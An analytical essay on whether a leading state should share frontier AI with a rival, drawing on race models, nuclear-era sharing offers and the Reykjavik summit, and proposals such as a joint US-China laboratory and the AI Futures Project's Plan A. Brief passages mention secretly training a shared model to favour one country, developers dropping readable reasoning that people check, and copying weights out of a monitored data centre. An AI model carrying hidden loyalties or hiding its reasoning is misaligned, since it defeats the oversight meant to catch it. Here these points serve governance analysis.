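Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that a leader may choose to let its rival catch up. They model two companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed that neither controls. Whenever the most capable system is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits.

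In the "pacing equilibrium", the trailing company develops at full speed until it catches up. The leading company slows down or pauses, sometimes after a short sprint, unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader accepts losing its lead because its rival will then have the same reason to avoid a disaster.

Whether this happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures the danger of racing ahead of safety. Let a be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed at which safety advances, where 1 is the companies' maximum speed.

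- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), permanent pacing is impossible and racing is an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, the companies may either race or pace.
- If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a small advantage and a hazard of 0.9. Either outcome is possible at that hazard. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, the leader slows down too. If it expects the rival to keep racing, the leader gets 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, so it races. The same two companies could end up safe or in a permanent race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

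No technology changes hands in this model, so the model offers more support for letting a rival catch up than for helping it do so. The leader earns more while it is ahead, and only the most capable system creates danger. The leader therefore has no reason to help the rival catch up sooner by giving its technology away.

Pacing is harder when companies learn about each other's systems only once those systems are in use, because one company can build up a lead before its rival responds. At moderate risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay in learning is short, but at high enough risk it lasts despite any delay because the danger alone deters companies from racing.

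### Which assumptions matter most

These models differ on closeness partly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the greatest danger when a tiny advantage decides the outcome and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is no final winner, and a company slightly behind still makes a profit. A government that expected AI to bring gradual gains would have more reason to let a rival catch up than one that expected it to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

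The models also differ in whether each side can respond to the other. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their level of safety once, so neither can reward the other for being careful. In Stafford and Trager's, states can end the agreement if one of them cheats, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies can change speed at any time. These cooperative results are more useful the faster a state can see and respond to what its rival does.

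Stafford and Trager's bargain also requires the laggard to stop its research, which removes the close race that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about. Both states would know, however, that if the agreement broke down, they would resume racing nearly level. That prospect helps to keep the leader to the agreement, but such a close race would also make a breakdown very dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how closeness can weaken an agreement in which both sides pause. In the main example, the laggard is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from what the leader has already discovered. If it secretly broke the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to copy. If it instead had as much compute as the leader and did all its own research, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

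The leader would have much less time to detect the cheating and respond. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which in the example would cost more than either country is willing to pay. An agreement would become possible if monitoring cost half as much. Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, so the months are not forecasts.

What the leader shares could therefore matter as much as how much it shares. Older models and research results would help the laggard while leaving it partly dependent on the leader's next discovery. A large supply of chips would let the laggard continue alone, which would reassure it more but give the leader less time to react if the laggard cheated.

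## What happened when states offered to share, or lost, decisive military technology?

No leading state has yet shared frontier AI to calm a rival, so the nearest evidence comes from nuclear weapons and missile defence. In 1946 and again in 1986, American leaders offered Moscow a share in a technology they thought decisive, and Moscow refused both times. The only transfer occurred when Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb.

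### Stimson's approach to Moscow

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, wanted President Truman to approach the Soviet Union at once. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he predicted that if America and Britain kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviet Union would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character".

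Stimson's advisers thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years. He cared less about the date than about whether the Soviets would by then be willing partners. He admitted that he was gambling on their good faith and that they might get a bomb a little sooner. But he thought it riskier to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would make them more suspicious and make them work harder on a bomb of their own.

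Stimson suggested three terms:

- The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same.
- It would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed never to use one without the others' consent.
- The three countries would exchange the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy.

He wanted Washington to make the offer directly, because he thought Moscow would not take a proposal from a large group of countries seriously. France, China and the United Nations could come in later.

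In July Stimson had advised going slowly until the Soviet Union gave its citizens real constitutional rights, and looking for ways to use the American head start to secure them. By September he thought such a demand would cause enough resentment to make agreement less likely.

Stimson proposed joint restraint and shared civilian science, but not sharing the bomb itself. Robert Patterson, his deputy and successor, supported the plan and noted that it left out the secret methods of producing weapons (Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). The plan is therefore poor evidence about what happens when a leading state gives its rival an equal weapon.

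Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September. According to the Truman Library's minutes, *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said they had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Most of those who took a clear position agreed with him, while three others wanted more study or a six-month delay. Treasury secretary Fred Vinson objected that the United States might give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked, though Chadefaux treats that disarmament as a successful bargain. Truman said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge.

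The next day a New York Times report, carried in New Zealand as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, described a proposal by the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. In the minutes, Wallace only calls for a peaceful approach and remarks that nobody can restrain science. Press reports could easily exaggerate a modest offer to share AI research in the same way.

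Truman never put Stimson's terms to Moscow in this form, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered. Secretary of State James Byrnes had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman bring up international consultation in a coming message to Congress, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Byrnes took up a more cooperative plan that December, after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets.

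### The Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans

The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led its expert advisers. Under the plan, as described in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every mine and plant that could serve a weapons programme. Countries could still build power stations, using fuel the authority had treated to make it unusable in bombs. Experts at the time wrongly believed this treatment was possible.

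The plan also prepared for the agreement's collapse. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if governments seized those on their soil, no great power would have a large advantage in plants. This partly addresses the commitment problem by limiting what a state could gain from breaking its word. The two sides would still have been unequal, because only the Americans had people who had already built a bomb.

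Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the plan much tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days after Baruch spoke in June 1946.

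| Plan | First steps | When the United States would give up its bombs | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | Both sides disclose their facilities in stages | At the end, with no fixed date | Mainly early warning |
| Baruch | The Soviet Union opens its resources to a survey | At the end | Swift punishment, with no veto |
| Gromyko | All countries ban atomic weapons | Within three months | Penalties under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

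Baruch and Gromyko each wanted the other side to take the main risk first. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Under Baruch's plan, they would have had to disclose information about both while the United States went on making bombs. Washington could then have abandoned the process and kept the information. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb.

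The Soviet Union also had reason to fear that inspection would make an attack easier, because inspectors would have found mines and laboratories that American bombers could then target. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection could have been thorough enough to satisfy the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness is a way to prevent preventive war, but in this case it might have shown the United States where to strike.

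American law weakened the offer further. In August 1946, while Baruch's plan was still under negotiation, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, its wartime partner. Soviet officials could reasonably wonder whether the same Congress would ever let the United Nations take over American plants.

In December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further. A more generous version would probably have failed too. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his memorandum. Forty years later, Gromyko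 said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

No American plan would have given Stalin a bomb, so his refusal is weak evidence of how a lagging state would respond to an offer of equal technology. It is better evidence of how such a state would respond to a staged agreement, in which it has to expose itself at the first step while the leader keeps its advantage until the last. Several proposals for limiting AI have the same problem.

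AI would be harder than nuclear technology to bring under an international authority. Companies develop most of it, it already has great commercial value, and many more people can work on it than could have enriched uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a state can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. A state might therefore accept nuclear parity and still want to be ahead in AI. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be more practical for superintelligence than a single powerful monopoly.

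### How the Soviet Union got the design

The Soviet Union already had much of the information that officials were debating whether to share. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, contacted Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in late 1944. He handed over information about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. In a statement published in 1997 in Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book *Bombshell*, Hall said he had thought an American monopoly was dangerous and had wanted to prevent it. He had particularly worried about what the United States might do if it fell into a depression after the war.

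Hall acted on the main argument for diffusion, but he could not set conditions. The Soviet Union promised nothing in return, and nobody in Washington had weighed the risk. Hall could not have known whether Stalin would use the bomb only to deter an attack or also to threaten his neighbours.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a much fuller description of the bomb. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had their own lighter and more powerful design, but political leaders preferred one they knew would work. The Soviet design passed its test in 1951.

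Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union usually range from one to three years. Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* suggests that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Even with the stolen design, they did not have one until 1949, the earliest date Stimson's advisers had estimated.

The theft saved no more than that because the design was only part of the work. The Soviet Union also had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. In 1946 it was still struggling with its first experimental reactor, and one historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. Stealing an AI model would save a country much more, though it would still need chips to run the model.

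Some of the help the Soviets received was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the atomic bomb project had worked. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, supported publication because he wanted to set clear limits on what people could discuss, and he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. For the second edition, Groves removed a passage about an unexpected problem in the American reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission. AI companies could likewise underestimate how useful a publication is to a rival, or draw attention to a sensitive detail by deleting it after publication.

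The leak did little to reassure anyone at first. A rival's weapon can deter a leader only if the leader knows about it, and most American planners did not know how close the Soviets were to having one. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The discovery of Soviet spying also damaged American trust, although historians disagree about how much it affected policy.

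### American talk of preventive war

For four years the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union, when the Soviets had no atomic bombs but would soon have them. Burdette and Demelash expect leaders to be most tempted to attack in this position. Generals including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz argued for using force before the Soviets caught up. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan, which had begun as an offer of international control.

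It is hard to know how many officials agreed. The historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans were not supposed to strike first.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. American planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Holloway recounts that in May 1949 a military committee concluded that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Many officials were also confident that they had plenty of time, and Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car.

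That complacency helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike might have become a realistic option if US leaders had known how fast the Soviet programme was moving and where its plants were.

The Soviet test made preventive war more acceptable to discuss. In February 1950 Newsweek reported that members of Congress had begun to talk about the subject, which had been "almost forbidden". That spring Paul Nitze, who was drafting a new national security strategy, thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly urged the country to be ready to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

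Marc Trachtenberg's article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) follows this thinking up to 1954. American officials believed their nuclear superiority was losing its value, and Trachtenberg argues that this belief affected policy far more than historians had recognised. In the first months of the Korean War, officials felt too weak to risk a wider conflict. By 1953 a huge arms build-up had made them bolder, but they expected the Soviet Union to be able to devastate the United States within a few years. In 1954 a planning group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war before that happened. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, despite his worries about the cost of deterrence.

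Serious discussion of preventive war grew after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, because the United States still had a large lead and could see it shrinking. It had more than 100 bombs by 1949 and many hundreds by the early 1950s, so it was also much better able to attack. This pattern counts against the view that ending a monopoly removes the danger. Powell's theory would predict it, since in it the expected speed of the decline matters more than whether the rival has its first weapon. Soviet bombs gave Washington a reason for caution only once Moscow could build and deliver enough of them.

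The spies may still have made war less likely. Without them, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1951 or 1952, when American troops were fighting in Korea and the United States had hundreds of bombs. A president would then have had less to fear from using those bombs. But the United States might also have been as cautious as it was before 1949, when its leaders chose not to attack a country that could not retaliate with atomic weapons. That restraint suggests that a temporary monopoly need not lead to war.

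### Did the bomb encourage Stalin in Korea?

Hall's attempt to prevent a war may have helped cause the Korean War, if the bomb made Stalin more willing to support aggression. Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, needed Stalin's permission to invade the South. North Korea invaded in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the war killed more than two million people.

The strongest evidence comes from Soviet records of Stalin's talks with Kim Il Sung in April 1950, which the historian Kathryn Weathersby introduced to Western readers. Stalin told Kim that the Americans seemed unlikely to intervene. His reasons included the Soviet bomb, the communist victory in China, and the new alliance between Moscow and Beijing.

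The timing suggests that the bomb alone was not enough. In late September 1949, less than a month after the test, the Soviet leadership rejected a North Korean request to attack. By the following April, the Chinese communists had won their civil war, and Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, had left out South Korea when he publicly described the American defence line in Asia. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua gives more weight to another motive. Stalin had just agreed to return a naval base and a railway in Manchuria to China, and may have hoped that a friendly Korea would provide ports to replace them.

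Stalin was also cautious during the war. He refused to send Soviet ground troops, insisted that Kim get Mao's approval, and later hid the fact that Soviet pilots were taking part. He had perhaps five bombs at the end of 1950, against about 300 American ones, and no good way to deliver them to the United States. He does not seem to have believed that the bomb made him safe from American retaliation.

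The bomb probably contributed modestly to a decision that had several causes. Even a modest contribution would matter in judging whether to share AI, because the arsenal was very small. A rival with a first-rate AI model might gain confidence more quickly, and might act against a neighbour instead of the leader. Bargaining models with two states leave out the possibility that the laggard's new security could harm people in a third country.

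### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

By 1986 the superpowers could destroy each other many times over. The fear now was that the United States would escape this balance through President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which aimed to shoot down incoming missiles, partly from space. If it worked, the United States could in theory attack first, then shoot down the few Soviet missiles that survived.

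Reagan tried to address this fear when he met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in October. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of their second meeting published by the National Security Archive, shows Reagan denying that the United States had such a capability or wanted one. He proposed a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of its defences. According to the record of the third meeting, also published by the Archive, he said the next morning that Americans would share the results of their research "out of our own self-interest", because a technology that everyone had would not be a threat.

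Reagan's offer to share missile defense technology was a nearly pure example of the case for diffusion, but Gorbachev did not believe it. He told Reagan that the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories. He said that sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

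Reagan may well have meant the offer, which Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) call "apparently sincere" in *The Reykjavik File*. But he had little more than two years left in office, and the defences would not be ready until long afterwards. A later president or Congress could have refused to hand anything over after the Soviet Union had destroyed its ballistic missiles, as the American proposal required. The offer therefore had the commitment problem it was supposed to solve, since the United States would have kept its side of the bargain last.

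Reagan cited the 1940s as proof of American good faith. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its atomic weapons when no other country had any, and that it could have dictated to the whole world but did not. Moscow saw the same history as an attempt to preserve the American monopoly, as Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov had said at the time of the 1946 offer, known as the Baruch Plan. American restraint during the monopoly supported Reagan's claim, but a rejected offer from four decades earlier was unlikely to persuade a Soviet leader.

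The talks broke down over testing. Gorbachev would accept ten years of deep cuts in nuclear weapons only if the United States confined its work on SDI to laboratories during that time. Reagan wanted all the testing allowed by the existing treaty on missile defence, and the two governments disagreed about what it allowed. Another National Security Archive *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records the last meeting, in which Reagan again said the Soviets could have the technology if they wanted it. Gorbachev kept returning to the word "laboratory". He wanted a limit he could check now, and he placed almost no value on the promise of future technology.

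It is unclear how much the Soviet Union feared an American attack. Gorbachev told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern, because the Soviet response would be different and cheaper. His scientists had advised him that decoys and extra warheads could overwhelm the defences even if they worked. Yet Savranskaya and Blanton describe a first strike from behind a shield as the ultimate nightmare of Soviet leaders, who remembered the German invasion of 1941. Both could be true, because a state that is behind but has a cheap countermeasure has less reason to attack and less need of its rival's technology, but may still prefer not to rely on that countermeasure.

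Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share SDI. That would have put Reagan under pressure to deliver, with the American military and foreign policy establishment strongly opposed and much of the public in favour. Accepting an unlikely promise can be worthwhile if refusing it gains nothing, but Gorbachev would have had to allow SDI testing in return.

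By 30 October Gorbachev had largely come round to Reagan's position on research, but it was too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove several of his aides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that giving up ballistic missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. Reykjavik still helped bring about later agreements, and Garthoff, in *Reykjavik Summit*, calls it in retrospect a breakthrough in strategic arms control. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles under inspection, without sharing any defence technology. The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan had described.

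An American president offering AI today would have one advantage over Reagan, because the technology already exists. The United States could hand over a working model on the day of the agreement and let Chinese engineers test it, so China would not have to disarm first and trust a later American government to deliver. However, private companies own the best models, and they would probably resist a transfer as strongly as the Pentagon resisted Reagan's plans.

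Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defenses because the United States would not share even milk factories. China could make a stronger version of that objection to an offer of frontier AI. It cannot buy the most advanced American chips, so its leaders would have good reason to doubt a sudden offer of the systems built with them. Relaxing some of the restrictions first would make the offer easier to believe, but it would also give up part of the American lead before China had agreed to anything.

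## What do the open sharing proposals involve, and would they work?

At Reykjavik, Reagan wanted Gorbachev to disarm first and trust a later American government to share its missile defences. Two recent proposals for sharing AI would require less trust. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to build their best AI together, so that neither has to wait for the other to share it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI's future, wants companies everywhere to publish their research, while the United States and China each keep the power to destroy the other's newest data centres.

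### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib first consider whether the two countries could limit AI as the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons. They call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because, while building fewer missiles frees money for housing or schools, giving up frontier AI would also mean losing new medicines, faster science and a great deal of wealth, all of which sharing would preserve.

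A simple exchange of models between the United States and China would fail because neither could be sure it was getting the other's best. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries jointly own the world's best AI laboratory. China would then have the best model because it had helped build it, and would not have to trust the United States to share it.

The laboratory would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and might be called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, giving it the world's largest stock of compute, and it would pay enough to attract the best researchers from each country. When an employee of an American company reveals a technique to a competitor, the company loses an advantage, but sharing that technique within the joint laboratory would speed up the work and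 help keep the two countries level.

The laboratory would train one base model and then adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values. The two countries would also split their inference compute (the computing power used to run models) roughly equally.

The equal split would require the United States to give up 45% of its inference compute, if RAND's estimate of a ten-to-one US lead in compute also holds for inference. That may be more than peace requires. In the worked example, the safest transfers left the laggard with a 0.32 to 0.46 chance of winning later. If equal AI raised China's chance to 0.50, the United States might do better to fight than to share, depending on how the two bargained afterwards.

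The joint laboratory handles the commitment problem better than a single gift of model weights would, because Chinese researchers would already be working on the next model and would know how to continue at home if the two governments quarrelled. The location of the computers, which Goldstein and Salib leave open, would determine what else China could keep. If most of them were in Texas, the United States could quickly seize them. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 addressed a similar problem by proposing to spread nuclear plants across several countries, and a joint AI laboratory could spread its computers in the same way.

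Each government would also have to trust a model that the other's citizens had helped to train. Someone on the staff could secretly train it to favour one country, and the other might not discover this until a crisis.

### Could either country build something better in secret?

The proposal works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other project, and Goldstein and Salib expect its money and talent to keep it there. That is plausible when the competitor is an outside company, but less so when it is one of the two governments. A secret American or Chinese project would start with everything the laboratory knew and keep receiving its discoveries through that country's citizens on the staff, so it could get ahead by adding anything the laboratory lacked.

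A government could also take compute from its country's own share, because chips that run AI systems for hospitals and banks can run AI systems that do AI research. Suppose the laboratory uses half of the two countries' combined compute for research, and each country gets a quarter to run its models. A government that diverted a fifth of its quarter would have 5 per cent of the total, or a tenth of what the laboratory uses. A project that small might still succeed if it needed only one good idea beyond those the laboratory had.

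Goldstein and Salib propose no inspections of how each country uses its share. Without inspections, each side would wonder whether the joint laboratory was really the best one, which is similar to the difficulty they identify in exchanging models.

Goldstein and Salib think powerful AI could unite the United States and China as a common enemy would, and they end with a story from the 1985 Geneva summit. Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. But the two leaders found it much harder to agree on sharing missile defences at Reykjavik a year later.

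### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project became well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story about how governments could avoid both outcomes. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the post *ai 2040 plan a thread*. Their announcement, also titled *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes the story as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

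Kokotajlo explains the plan's four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- Governments buy time by banning runaway "intelligence explosions".
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. They keep the model weights secure and their customers' conversations private.
- Other companies and countries catch up with the frontier.
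- If the agreement breaks down, the two sides destroy the data centres built since it began.

Kokotajlo says the first two principles would bring about the third. If the leader cannot rush ahead and everyone can read its methods, its rivals will gradually catch up. He thinks this would remove most of the special danger of war during the development of superintelligence, because no country would face sudden disempowerment. The agreement would also become more valuable each year, as both economies came to depend on data centres they would lose if it failed.

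In the story, the deal begins in 2029, and AI development stops for about six months while inspectors set up their equipment. It then resumes under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use millions of them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Even on this slower path, economies would grow by up to 100 per cent a year, which is extremely fast by past standards.

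Inspection is feasible because most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips, partly through manufacturers' sales records. They could control new chips by placing auditors in the few factories that make them. Kokotajlo estimates the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Until the equipment was ready, inspectors could check that chips were switched off by touching them to feel whether they were cold.

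Unlike the joint laboratory, Plan A would keep companies competing, and each government would regulate its own. Kokotajlo says the United States would also keep its lead in compute but give up its lead in algorithms. The size of the compute lead would change greatly, however, as Tom Davidson's figures show in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

| | United States | China | Other countries |
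|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The American advantage over China would fall from 10:1 to less than 2:1. In bargaining terms, this is a sensible way to share power. China would have less to fear each year, and the American decline would be slow enough for concessions to offset it. The main danger is that the agreement might not last.

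### How much research to publish

The AI Futures Project considers four levels of openness and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each of the first three.

| Option | Where the research stays | Who can check it | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Public, except for weights, much of the training data and a few sensitive details | Anyone | 67% |
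| Filtered transparency | Inside a guarded site, though researchers come and go and edited reports get out | American and Chinese auditors | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Inside a guarded site that researchers and auditors cannot leave | Auditors living on the site | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research | Inspectors who count chips | No new progress to leak |

The project calls these estimates very rough and would like security experts to replace them. Suppose American researchers made ten months' worth of algorithmic progress and everything that leaked reached China. By these estimates, China would gain 6.7 months' worth of progress under total transparency, 4.7 under filtered transparency and 1.4 under algorithmic security, without doing the research itself.

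Total transparency would still leave a third of the progress unshared, because some of it consists of huge training datasets and other things that an outsider cannot learn by reading. Some knowledge would leak under even the strictest security, since a researcher can memorise an important idea, and a clever one could hide information in an innocent-looking report.

The AI Futures Project counts this leakage as a drawback because a secret laboratory could use the published methods, but it is the main benefit for a government afraid of falling behind. The methods would reach both China's open projects and any hidden military one, so it would be hard to get the benefit without the drawback.

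The project still prefers total transparency, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret laboratories. Government officials might not recognise a dangerous experiment, and the people best able to explain it would work for the company that wanted to run it. If the research were public, rival companies and university scientists could point out the danger. The post *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan, because governments would use it to decide what to regulate.

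Publication would also make it less profitable to race for new methods. For example, many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which people can check for signs of trouble. A company might develop a more efficient model whose reasoning nobody could read if that gave it an advantage over competitors. If it had to publish the method at once, competitors would copy it and most of the advantage would disappear. A lead of a few weeks might still be worth something, so some incentive would remain.

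To publish the research while guarding the weights, developers would run the models that serve customers in separate data centres. In the research data centres, a public record would show everything that entered or left, and a limit of about one megabyte per second would keep anyone from copying out a whole model. Alexander says stealing the weights over such a connection would take decades, but this would be true only of a model of several hundred terabytes. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about one terabyte, and a thief using the whole connection could copy it in about 12 days. For models of that size, security would depend on someone noticing the theft in the public record.

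Filtered transparency would give China less information but might still reassure it, because Chinese auditors could watch American research from inside and report on it. Algorithmic security would be much less reassuring, because the auditors could not leave or freely describe what they had seen, and China would have to trust their judgement almost blindly.

Kokotajlo also mentions a way to check compliance that would leak very little. Chinese inspectors would bring a device containing their own AI systems into an American data centre. The systems would examine all the centre's activity and report only whether it broke the rules, and the Americans would then destroy the device. American inspectors would do the same in China. Nobody has built this yet. If it worked, each country could confirm, without learning the other's methods, that the other was not rushing ahead, which would remove much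 of the reason for sharing those methods.

Kokotajlo argued for total transparency more strongly than his co-authors, some of whom thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He also thinks total transparency is probably the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt.

### Destroying the new data centres

Plan A would allow compute to grow while governments held back software improvements. Davidson argues that if the agreement then collapsed, both countries could race with far more chips than they had at the start. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040, and every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

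The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American and Chinese chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. As a cruder backup, each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada. If relations broke down, each side could seize or destroy its rival's computers without bombing the rival's home territory. Kokotajlo hopes this would give the two countries a way to avoid a world war.

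Davidson doubts that it would work. A government that broke the agreement might finish its intelligence explosion before anyone noticed, or copy out the new model's weights just before losing its data centres. It might also have secretly disabled the codes or sent troops to guard the data centres. The arrangement would be even harder with more than two AI powers. For example, China might be able to reach European data centres that America couldn't, so America would have to rely on China to destroy them.

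Davidson mainly doubts that any government would actually punish a cheat. The fear of retaliation that deters countries from launching a nuclear attack would, under Plan A, deter them from enforcing the agreement. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then, Davidson thinks, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against export controls on its chips, and that the lobbying against destroying most of the economy would be far stronger.

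Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should have serious consequences for the government that does it, so that nobody does it over a tariff. A government would accept those consequences only to stop something worse, such as a rival about to take over the world. For lesser dangers it would use ordinary diplomatic pressure. He accepts that a country might doubt its rivals' threats and build superintelligence anyway. He thinks the rivals would let this happen only if they believed the risk was fairly low, though they might be wrong.

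The destruction would also affect the two countries unequally. Forethought notes that each would keep its pre-deal chips in storage, safe from attack. Once the new data centres were destroyed, the American compute advantage over China would jump from less than 2:1 back to 10:1. China would still have the published algorithms, so it would be better off than before the deal. But it would suffer the kind of sudden relative decline that Powell associates with war. It would therefore be reluctant to punish American cheating, while the United States might be tempted to start the destruction for its own benefit.

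The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes the opposite scenario, in which China's economy depends less on AI chips and China destroys everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Either country might also worry that an unstable leader would do so on impulse. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but there is no equally clear sign that a dangerous intelligence explosion has begun, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

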